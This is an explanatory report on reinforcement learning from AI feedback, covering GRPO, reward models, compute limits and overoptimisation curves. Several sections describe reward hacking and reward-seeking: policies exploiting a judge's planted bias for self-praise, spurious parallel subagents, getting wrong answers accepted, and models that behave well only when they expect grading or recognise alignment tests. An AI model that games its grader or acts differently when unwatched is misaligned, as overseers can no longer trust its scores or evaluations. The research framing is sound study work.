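# Reward Hacking and Compute Limits in Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback

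## How a model is trained on another model's judgments

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on scores that another AI model gives to its answers. It is part of post-training, which follows the initial training on a very large body of text and turns a text predictor into an assistant that can follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes its scores from people who compare answers. Human scoring is slow and expensive, and people struggle to assess a long proof or a thousand-line program. An AI model can score answers in bulk, including answers to questions that have no answer key.

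The model in training is the *policy*, and the model whose score serves as the reward is the *judge*. How far developers can scale this method depends largely on whether the policy learns to get high scores without producing better outputs, and on how much compute the training needs as it grows. Both depend on how the training loop uses the judge's scores to change the policy.

### From a score to an update

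In each training step, the training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, for each prompt. The judge scores each rollout. The program converts the scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better each rollout did than the others on the same prompt. It then adjusts the policy's weights so that tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely. The updated policy writes the next batch of rollouts, and the process repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. RL compute is the total computation used in this process, including the judge's.

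In the standard loop, a judge may write a page on why an answer fails, but the policy update uses only the score and applies it to the whole rollout. Training therefore makes any behavior that tends to raise the score more common, including behavior nobody wanted.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a simple version of this loop as its baseline. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, answers competition-style mathematics questions. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay frozen. It receives the question and the visible solution, but not the private reasoning the policy writes first. The judge votes eight times on each rollout and the reward is the average, so a solution accepted in six of the eight votes gets 0.75. A rollout whose private reasoning is in the wrong format gets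 a reward of −1 regardless of its solution.

Training does not usually maximise the reward on its own. The common objective, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out for RLHF and extend to RLAIF, subtracts a charge for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

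Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $r$ the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the original model to write a certain answer, the value for that answer is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. The penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward was reasonably accurate at the start of training. It applies to good and bad changes alike, so a high $\beta$ slows both.

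The algorithm that turns scores into updates in much of this work is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. As *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays it out, the policy writes $G$ responses to each query, and each response's advantage is its reward after normalisation within that group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. The update also clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move far on the strength of one batch, and it includes the KL penalty.

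If one rollout in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.354, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of $0.875/0.354$, or about 2.47. If six earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.463, so each successful rollout gets an advantage of only about 0.54.

| Rewarded rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each rewarded rollout | Advantage of each unrewarded rollout | Rewarded rollout, if only the mean is subtracted |
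|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 | +0.875 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 | +0.50 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 | +0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

GRPO thus reinforces rare successes most strongly. This is useful when the success is real, since a rare correct solution to a hard problem is what the policy most needs to learn from, but it also amplifies the judge's mistakes. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the judge accepts one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.47, the largest possible in a group of eight and more than four times what each correct answer gets in a group where six succeed.

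When every rollout in a group earns the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore calls for scores that differ whenever answers differ in quality, rise with quality, and keep partial credit instead of reducing it to pass or fail. The reward should also account for the number of criteria a prompt has, since prompts with more criteria tend to be harder to assess.

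The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. This gives the figures in the table's last column and reduces the extra weight on rare successes from about 4.6 to 3.5 times. Moonshot also penalizes the squared log-ratio between the new policy and the one that generated the rollouts, whereas the standard objective penalizes distance from the policy at the start of training. Moonshot's penalty limits the change at each step, but the formula does not keep the policy close to its starting point over a long run.

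### People, judges and answer keys

The loop is indifferent to where the reward comes from. In RLHF, people see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a network that outputs a single number, to predict those choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

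$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

Even in RLHF, a model provides the reward at each training step. Humans contribute the comparisons used to train that model.

RLAIF uses the same mathematics as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but a model compares or scores the outputs instead of a person. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces these judgments with a program that compares the final answer with a reference, or runs code the policy wrote against unit tests, and returns 1 or 0.

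Neither RLAIF nor RLVR relies on people to rate the policy's answers. People still write the principles, scoring criteria, reference answers and tests, and some judges were first trained on human preference data, but this work does not grow with the number of rollouts. Once a judge or checker exists, a developer can run ten times as many rollouts without hiring anyone, and the remaining limits are compute and the quality of the reward. Because both methods share these limits, results from RLVR are relevant to how far RLAIF can scale.

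Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that an AI judge's rewards reflect its blind spots and stylistic preferences, which the policy can learn to cater to. They argue that an answer checker, by contrast, is accurate about the answer but checks nothing else, so it rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as highly as a sound derivation. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) attributes RLVR's narrow scope to its dependence on well-structured reference answers, which mathematics, coding and logic puzzles have but most other subjects lack.

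That paper's remedy is a model that compares a free-form answer with a reference, which makes the two methods harder to distinguish. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, classes such a model as RLVR, but the label matters less than the fact that a model, which can err, still judges the answer. StepFun uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. The model-based verifiers beat a rule-based mathematics checker by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps. Judging is much easier with a reference. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter judge exceeded 90% accuracy on verifiable questions when given the true answer.

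### The forms that AI feedback takes

The first well-known version was Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They started with a model that RLHF had already made helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In the first stage, which was supervised, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and was then trained on the rewrites. In the second stage, an AI model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices were used to train a reward model. These AI labels covered harmlessness, while people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. A year later, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human ones on summarisation and found that people liked the resulting models about equally well. They also tried dropping the reward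 model and having a language model score answers directly during training.

Direct scoring is attractive because a reward model trained once on old comparisons may be inaccurate on the answers a policy produces after it has changed a lot. But if the judge is asked only to rate an answer from 1 to 10, the score depends heavily on the judge's own preferences. Judges are therefore given a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for scoring an open-ended answer.

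In the heart-focused medical work, the training program queries a separate judge model once per criterion, giving it the conversation and the answer. The judge returns a yes or no with a short justification. Each criterion has a weight, positive for things a good answer contains and negative for things it should avoid. An answer earns the sum of the weights of the positive criteria that the judge marks as met, and the maximum is the sum of all the positive weights. The program keeps a separate tally for the negative criteria. If the positive criteria weigh 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first two, it earns 8 of 10 points before any deductions. This method replaces one large question with several small ones, but each requires a separate call to the judge.

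Small choices in the scoring scale can affect training. StepFun's judge for research reports marks each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied, but the company found that the middle grade often didn't match expert preferences. It therefore converts the three grades into a two-valued reward, and reports clearer signals and faster convergence. This seems to conflict with the medical paper's advice to preserve partial credit, but the two are compatible if partial credit comes from adding up many criteria rather than from a vague grade on any one.

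The other main development is the *generative reward model*, a judge that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. An ordinary reward model maps an answer to a number, while a generative one can first work through a calculation or check a claim against the prompt. A developer can also sample it repeatedly and take a vote. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own judgments, with voting, as feedback on its answers to open-ended questions. On RewardBench, a test of whether a judge picks the better of two answers, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0 on average with one judgment and 89.6 with a majority vote of six. StepFun's version compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the new one is better.

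Developers can train a model to judge answers, just as they train other skills. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models each apply a rubric to a set of sample answers, and the median credit for each criterion becomes the target. A smaller judge model is then trained with reinforcement learning, with one reward for well-formed output and another for matching the targets. Its written reasoning is not supervised. This procedure counts as RLVR because a program checks the judge's output. But the targets are other models' opinions, so if most of those models make the same error, the judge is rewarded for repeating it.

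### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Every one of these scores is a stand-in. The *true reward* $r^{*}(x,y)$ is the quality the developer cares about; the *proxy reward* $\tilde r(x,y)$ is the number used in training. Wang, Tian and colleagues define the gap between them as

$$\Delta(x,y)=r^{*}(x,y)-\tilde r(x,y)$$

A gap between the proxy and the true reward does little harm by itself, because an imperfect proxy can still rank answers sensibly. It becomes harmful when training shifts the policy towards answers that score high on the proxy but not on the true reward. *Reward hacking* is gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task better. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some stricter definitions also require the true reward to fall.

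For an AI judge it helps to split the error in two. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score $J$ as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $B$ is the sum of the judge's systematic biases, such as a liking for length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. In their terms hacking is under way when the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. Averaging eight votes, as the DeepMind team did, shrinks the noise. It does nothing about a bias that all eight votes share, and a shared bias is what a policy can find and exploit, since it pays out every time.

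The team planted a weakness in a judge by adding a bonus to the score of any answer that explicitly praised itself. They then used this judge to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions. The model learned to praise its own answers, and the judge's score kept rising after the score without the bonus had stopped improving. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training and 36.1 after. When trained without the planted bias, it scored 47.4. Because the researchers planted the weakness themselves, the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a judge's weakness, but not how often or how soon models find the weaknesses that judges have naturally.

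A policy can hack a reward even when no AI judge is involved. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to split large tasks among parallel copies of a model, and encouraged this with a bonus for starting copies. A policy can exploit that bonus by starting many copies without dividing the task in any meaningful way, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". Moonshot added a second bonus for subtasks that the copies finished, and reduced both bonuses to zero during training so that the reward came to depend on the result of the task itself.

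### What developers report using

In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one network is both policy and judge for tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek scores easily verified tasks with simple rule-based checkers or test cases. For the rest, it has replaced the conventional reward model trained on human annotations with rubrics and a generative reward model, which is the policy itself. DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to the judging as well as the answering, so that the reasoning the model learns for one is available for the other.

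DeepSeek-V3 had judged its own answers two years earlier, and V4 adds training the model to answer and judge together. DeepSeek states that this makes scoring highly robust and needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Its account of the method doesn't include a comparison with a separate judge or specify how the model is rewarded for judging, though that reward is presumably based on the human annotations. Sharing weights has the advantage that the judge cannot fall behind the policy, but it may also make the judge miss the policy's mistakes.

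V4 also changes where the judge's influence enters training. DeepSeek first uses GRPO to train separate specialists for domains such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It then uses more than ten specialists as teachers in *on-policy distillation*, which replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model. A single student model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' word-by-word probabilities on them. The student receives no judge's score at this stage, but it copies what the specialists learned from their judges' scores, which would include any hack that one of them had picked up.

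Moonshot uses a similar method with more components. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model trained with both verifiable rewards and a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model scores its own open-ended answers. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first trained the model as a judge on a mix of open-source and in-house preference datasets. For K2.5, Moonshot kept rule-based rewards for tasks with checkable answers and used generative reward models for general tasks. It also added these reward models to the verified rewards for coding and search agents, to grade qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of the finished product. Moonshot says it uses several alternative rubrics there to reduce reward hacking. Its summary of the larger *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding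 domains but not the source of the reward.

Anthropic, where Constitutional AI began, is less specific about its current models. It writes that *Claude's Constitution*, now a long description of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude, "plays a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as aiming for behaviour in line with that document. That description does not specify how much of the reward comes from AI judges. Anthropic also still uses human ratings. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists preference selection among the jobs of its paid crowd workers, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

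Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that RLAIF could become the dominant form of post-training for tasks without ground-truth labels, because one judge can cover many kinds of task without a hand-built reward for each. They also consider it natural for developers to use each generation of model as the judge when training the next. This is a forecast, not an account of how Google trains Gemini. However, they think reward hacking limits how many steps of such training a developer can usefully run.

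## Four views of what limits training on AI feedback

Researchers disagree about what will limit training on AI feedback. Some expect the policy to become too capable for its judge to assess. Others expect training to require too much compute, however good the judge is. Several developers of large models think better methods keep postponing both limits. Others, mostly safety researchers, worry that scores will keep rising while the models become harder to trust. Much of the argument is about RLVR, where the reward is easier to study, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to an AI judge.

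### Reward hacking sets the limit

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no test, rubric or reward model can close the gap between the proxy reward and what a person wants, because people often cannot state all their expectations until they see an answer that violates one. Training then widens the gap, and the paper calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective".

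The next premise is that the policy improves during training and a fixed judge does not. The Qwen team thinks coding agents now produce complex programs more easily than anyone can verify them, which reverses the usual assumption in computer science that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Kenton and colleagues argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, as a judge from the previous generation usually would be.

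A developer who has the correct answers could test the policy at intervals during training and keep the best version. But RLAIF is most useful for tasks without known answers, such as summarising long documents, open-ended research or weighing one value against another. Kenton and colleagues point out that the developer then cannot see when quality has peaked, and has to rely on training to converge to a good policy.

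On this view, training past some point teaches the policy to persuade the judge, and extra compute only takes it further in that direction. If quality peaks at step 500, a budget for 5,000 steps yields no further improvement.

The Qwen team explains why a better judge is hard to find. A reward must be easy to produce at scale, reflect what the person wants, and continue to do so as the policy grows stronger and optimizes against it. Unit tests scale easily and are fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the person wants. AI judges also scale easily and can assess much more of it, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them. A judge can also saturate, giving nearly every answer the same high score, so that most advantages fall to zero.

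*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, applies the same reasoning to long tasks. It argues that verifying what an agent did is often a bigger obstacle than the agent's capability. The reward has to reflect what the agent actually did, which may differ from the logged summary, and the evidence behind the agent's answer has to be genuine.

These researchers have not given up on the method. The Qwen team concludes that no *fixed* reward can last, and that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers as the policy improves. Kenton and colleagues favour training the policy to criticise answers, so that the judge gets more help as the policy becomes more capable. The weak step in the argument is its claim of inevitability. Optimisation that goes on long enough may well find every flaw in a judge, but training runs end, and a flaw the policy would find only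 after that does no harm.

### Compute sets the limit

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning returns little per unit of compute and looked efficient only because developers had started with almost no compute devoted to it. This problem would remain even if the judge were perfect.

An earlier essay by Ord, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), offers a reason for the poor returns. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of existing text and then finds out what the token was. Ord puts the information gained at about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. In RLVR the policy may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is $p$, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

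$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when the policy succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.08 bits at 99%. A 10,000-token rollout therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pre-training. For agents whose rollouts run to a million tokens, the ratio is a hundred times worse.

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that training may fall well short of them. The information from the two kinds of training also differs in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of what a model learns in pre-training is incidental detail, such as the exact wording of a hastily written comment. Partial credit could raise the limit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

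Ord wrote about checkable rewards, but the argument applies almost as well to RLAIF. The average of eight yes-or-no votes from an AI judge can take nine values, so it carries at most $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits, and some of that is noise. The judge's written criticism contains far more information, but the standard update discards it. Each call to the judge also uses more compute.

The remaining premise is about how much RL costs. Ord estimates that developers need 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, which is the compute a finished model uses to answer. Scaling up RL was affordable while it cost about 1% as much as pre-training, because a tenfold increase raised the total training cost by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps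 in reasoning ability from cheap RL. After that, most gains would have to come from letting models think for longer, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

In his essay, Ord also hypothesizes that reinforcement learning broadens a model's abilities less than pre-training does. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, so the early GPT models had abilities that surprised the people who released them. Reinforcement learning can take a model very far in a narrow area, as DeepMind's Go program showed, but that program could not play even tic-tac-toe. Ord therefore expects large gains on the tasks developers train for and fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere.

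### Neither limit lasts

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, replies to Ord that these figures describe particular models at a particular time. It argues that the data on RL are limited, that better algorithms and training tasks can increase the returns, and that the price of any given capability falls quickly. It accepts that the gains from RL come largely through longer reasoning.

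Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that RL is scaling just as pre-training did. He has held since 2017 that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients: compute, plenty of varied data, long training, and an objective that can "scale to the moon". He counts reaching a goal as such an objective, whether the rewards are subjective, as in RLHF, or objective, as in mathematics and code.

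Amodei thinks RL is going through the same change that pretraining went through between GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide range of web text. RL developers are now broadening their training in a similar way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, the narrowness that Ord describes comes from the choice of training tasks, and a wider choice would fix it.

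If progress is also predictable, developers can plan around the costs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Devvrit and colleagues, argues that performance under stable training recipes follows regular curves, so developers can forecast a large run from small ones. It also finds that different recipes level off at different levels of performance, so a plateau may be due to the recipe rather than to RL itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports "smooth, predictable gains" from more RL, including on tasks outside the training set.

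Developers can also improve their verifiers. Cognition built its coding model SWE-2 on Kimi K3, which had already been through extensive RL. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that further training still showed "substantial headroom". Cognition uses earlier versions of SWE-2 to harden the verifiers that train later ones. This is close to what the Qwen team recommends, so the two camps differ here mainly in how long they expect verifiers to keep up with the models they train.

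Any limit measured today therefore depends on today's recipes, hardware and judges. The case for RLAIF in particular is weaker because Meta and Cognition are reporting on their own products, and because programs can check much of the work in Cognition's field, coding. Amodei's remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Amodei is almost certain that models will learn to do them, because skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over to others. If those skills carry over far enough, developers will need AI judges less, so the judges' limits will matter less.

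*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) points out that some models now keep improving when they spend far more compute on a task than they ever spent on one in training. This supports both sides. Developers may be able to train on shorter rollouts, which would ease Ord's information problem where it is worst, but the gains still come through inference, as Ord predicted.

### The limit is trust

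Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that people could be unable to rely on the result of RL even if it keeps raising scores at a price developers can pay.

They argue that an accurate grader's scores cannot distinguish a policy that tries to do the task from one that works out what the grader wants and supplies it. The two behave alike and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the first. When the grader makes a mistake, the second policy earns more and training strengthens it. Apollo's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* states the difficulty in general terms: "you structurally cannot reward models for not trying to achieve high reward".

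*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo and OpenAI, calls a model *reward-seeking* when it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests is reward hacking even if it never reasons about a grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly wherever it expects to be graded. A perfect judge would end reward hacking, but a reward-seeking model could still misbehave when nobody was grading it.

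Alignment tests are also graded, and Højmark and colleagues argue that a good result may therefore no longer distinguish models with the intended values from models that have recognised the test. Penalising bad behaviour may not help, since the model could revise its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They expect reward-seeking to grow because every frontier developer is scaling up RL and models are becoming more aware of their circumstances. Apollo Research concludes that RL can produce models that act against their developers' intentions when the models believe doing so will earn more reward.

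MIRI reaches a similar position by considering model capability. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) argues that more capable models have more ways to cheat on hard tasks, and that nobody has found a remedy that keeps working as capabilities grow rapidly.

Reward hacking would do the most harm where people most need help. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay addressed to safety researchers, describes a possible future in which AI advisers tell users what they want to hear and AI systems produce alignment research that looks promising but does not work. The essay acknowledges that companies have strong commercial reasons to fix hacking, since it makes their models less useful and slows the scaling of RL, but warns that some might remove only the hacks they can see.

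People who hold this view leave important parts of it unresolved. Rogero reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Apollo lists as an open question whether reward-seeking models are harder to align, and suggests that current models probably pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. A model that sought approval as a means to some later goal would be much more worrying, because alignment training might not change that goal.

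### What each view predicts

| What sets the limit | What this view predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | With a fixed judge, true quality peaks and then falls while the score rises, and it falls sooner when the judge is weaker | Long runs against a fixed judge that never reach a peak |
| Compute | Returns dwindle even with a perfect answer checker, and gains stay close to the trained tasks | Steady, broad gains after RL has become a large part of the training bill |
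| Neither for long | Each plateau gives way to a new recipe or judge, at a falling price | A plateau that survives several changes of recipe and judge |
| Trust | Scores and real ability both rise, but behaviour changes with the model's beliefs about grading | Models whose conduct stays the same whatever they believe about the grader |

Reward hacking and compute can both limit training, and the tighter limit then determines how long training is useful. If the budget covers $N_c$ steps and the judge remains reliable for $N_h$, the developer gets roughly $\min(N_c, N_h)$ useful steps. In a hypothetical case, the developer can afford 10,000 steps but the judge remains reliable for only 4,000, so paying for more steps would not help. A better judge might remain reliable for 12,000 steps but double the cost of each one, which would cut the affordable number to 5,000. Useful training would then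 rise from 4,000 steps to 5,000, and compute would become the limit.

The optimists disagree directly with Ord about what the next tenfold increase in RL compute will achieve. Their view conflicts with the Qwen team's only if verifiers eventually fail to keep pace. It is fully compatible with Apollo's, but that combination is the most uncomfortable because capability would grow steadily and people would hand over more work that they cannot check.

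### The questions that divide them

1. How badly can a policy fool its judge, and does a stronger judge prevent this or only postpone it? Postponing it is enough if the delay outlasts the training run.
2. Do frontier models show the damage? Developers combine many rewards and checks, so a weakness that ruins a small experiment may do little in production, or may simply be harder to see. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes a future in which models excel at everything developers put into a benchmark and still disappoint in the real world. Millidge thinks this unlikely.
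3. What does more RL compute return, now that RL is no longer a negligible part of the cost?
4. Can compute buy a sounder judge? If it can, reward hacking becomes one more item in the budget. If a judge's errors persist at any price, it remains a separate limit.
5. Do defences against hacking hold as the policy grows more capable, and do they change what the model aims at or only what it shows?
6. Do errors compound when models judge and train their successors? John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, tells Patel that progress may stay slower than expected because models "can't check themselves well enough". A mistake that one generation overlooks could then become part of what the next one learns.

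## How quickly a policy learns to fool its judge

In small experiments, a policy can learn to fool an AI judge within a few dozen training steps. How far it gets seems to depend more on the judge's flaws than on how the judge compares with the policy. The best-known measurements come from RLHF, where true quality rose for a while before it fell. Some recent experiments with AI judges found almost no rise.

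### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect at OpenAI without paying people to rate answers at every stage. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, replaced the human raters. The researchers used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against one of the small models and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

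They expressed the result as a function of how far the policy had moved from its starting point, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For reinforcement learning, the gold model's score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting policy. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly true reward climbs, and $\beta$ sets how soon the climb gives way. Differentiating puts the peak at $d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^{*}$. At about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain has gone, and further training leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. The peak is sensitive to $\beta$. In an illustrative case with $\alpha=1$, cutting $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

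As the reward model grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly while $\alpha$ hardly changed. A larger reward model therefore allowed more training before the peak and made the peak higher, but did not remove it.

Gao and colleagues offer two reasons for the shape of the curve, one of which is noise. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus random error, then selecting high-scoring answers partly selects for errors that raised the score. When the error varies as much as the true quality does, true reward still rises, but only half as much as the score. Noise of this kind therefore makes training less efficient but cannot make true reward fall.

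The fall comes from the other cause, which is that the policy, as it changes, writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Patterns that held for the old answers then stop holding. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy keeps writing longer answers after length has stopped helping.

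The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how much the Qwen team's advice to keep rebuilding verifiers would help. If a developer splits a distance $d$ into $k$ equal legs and trains a new reward model before each one, the final gain rises by $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across legs, which the researchers did not test.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the formula on methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences served as the measure of true quality. The formula fitted well here too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

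In the 2022 experiments, a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The more capable policy therefore did not exploit the reward model any faster, though the team compared only two sizes. The team also thought its models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that the curve might no longer hold once models could.

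### Judges that see no reference answer

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), Haosen Wang ran a comparable experiment with language models as judges. The policies were the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Wang gave a frozen judge the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and asked it whether the final answer was right. The reward depended on how much more likely the judge was to answer "Yes" than "No". Wang trained 12 combinations of policy and judge with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps and no KL penalty.

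Under a judge with 3 billion parameters, the share of the smaller policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91 in 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The table gives that policy's results under all seven of its judges. The Llama models come from Meta and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Judge | Judge's AUC at the start | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct at step 150 (0.33 at start) | Hacking depth |
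|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hacking depth measures how far the judge's false-positive rate has moved from its starting value towards 1, averaged over steps 101 to 150. The 3B Qwen judge accepted 27% of the small policy's wrong answers before training and 86% late in training, which is about four fifths of the way from 27% to 100%.

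None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy by more than 0.04 at any point. This differs from the curve of Gao and colleagues, in which optimizing against the proxy first improves performance and later reduces it. Here the judges already accepted many wrong answers at step 0, and training moved the policy towards those answers from the start.

Flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe was too weak to improve the policies. Wang therefore repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy's accuracy then rose by 0.054 on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judge caused the flat accuracy for that policy. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. This recipe may not be able to improve the smaller policy much under any reward, although training with several of the judges still made it much worse.

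A developer watching only the training runs could have missed all this, because the accuracy of the policy's training rollouts rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Wang checked four of those 11 and found that the policies had mostly become more consistent. A policy samples its words with some randomness during training, and early on this often led it away from its most probable answer. Later it gave that answer more reliably, but the answer was not correct any more often.

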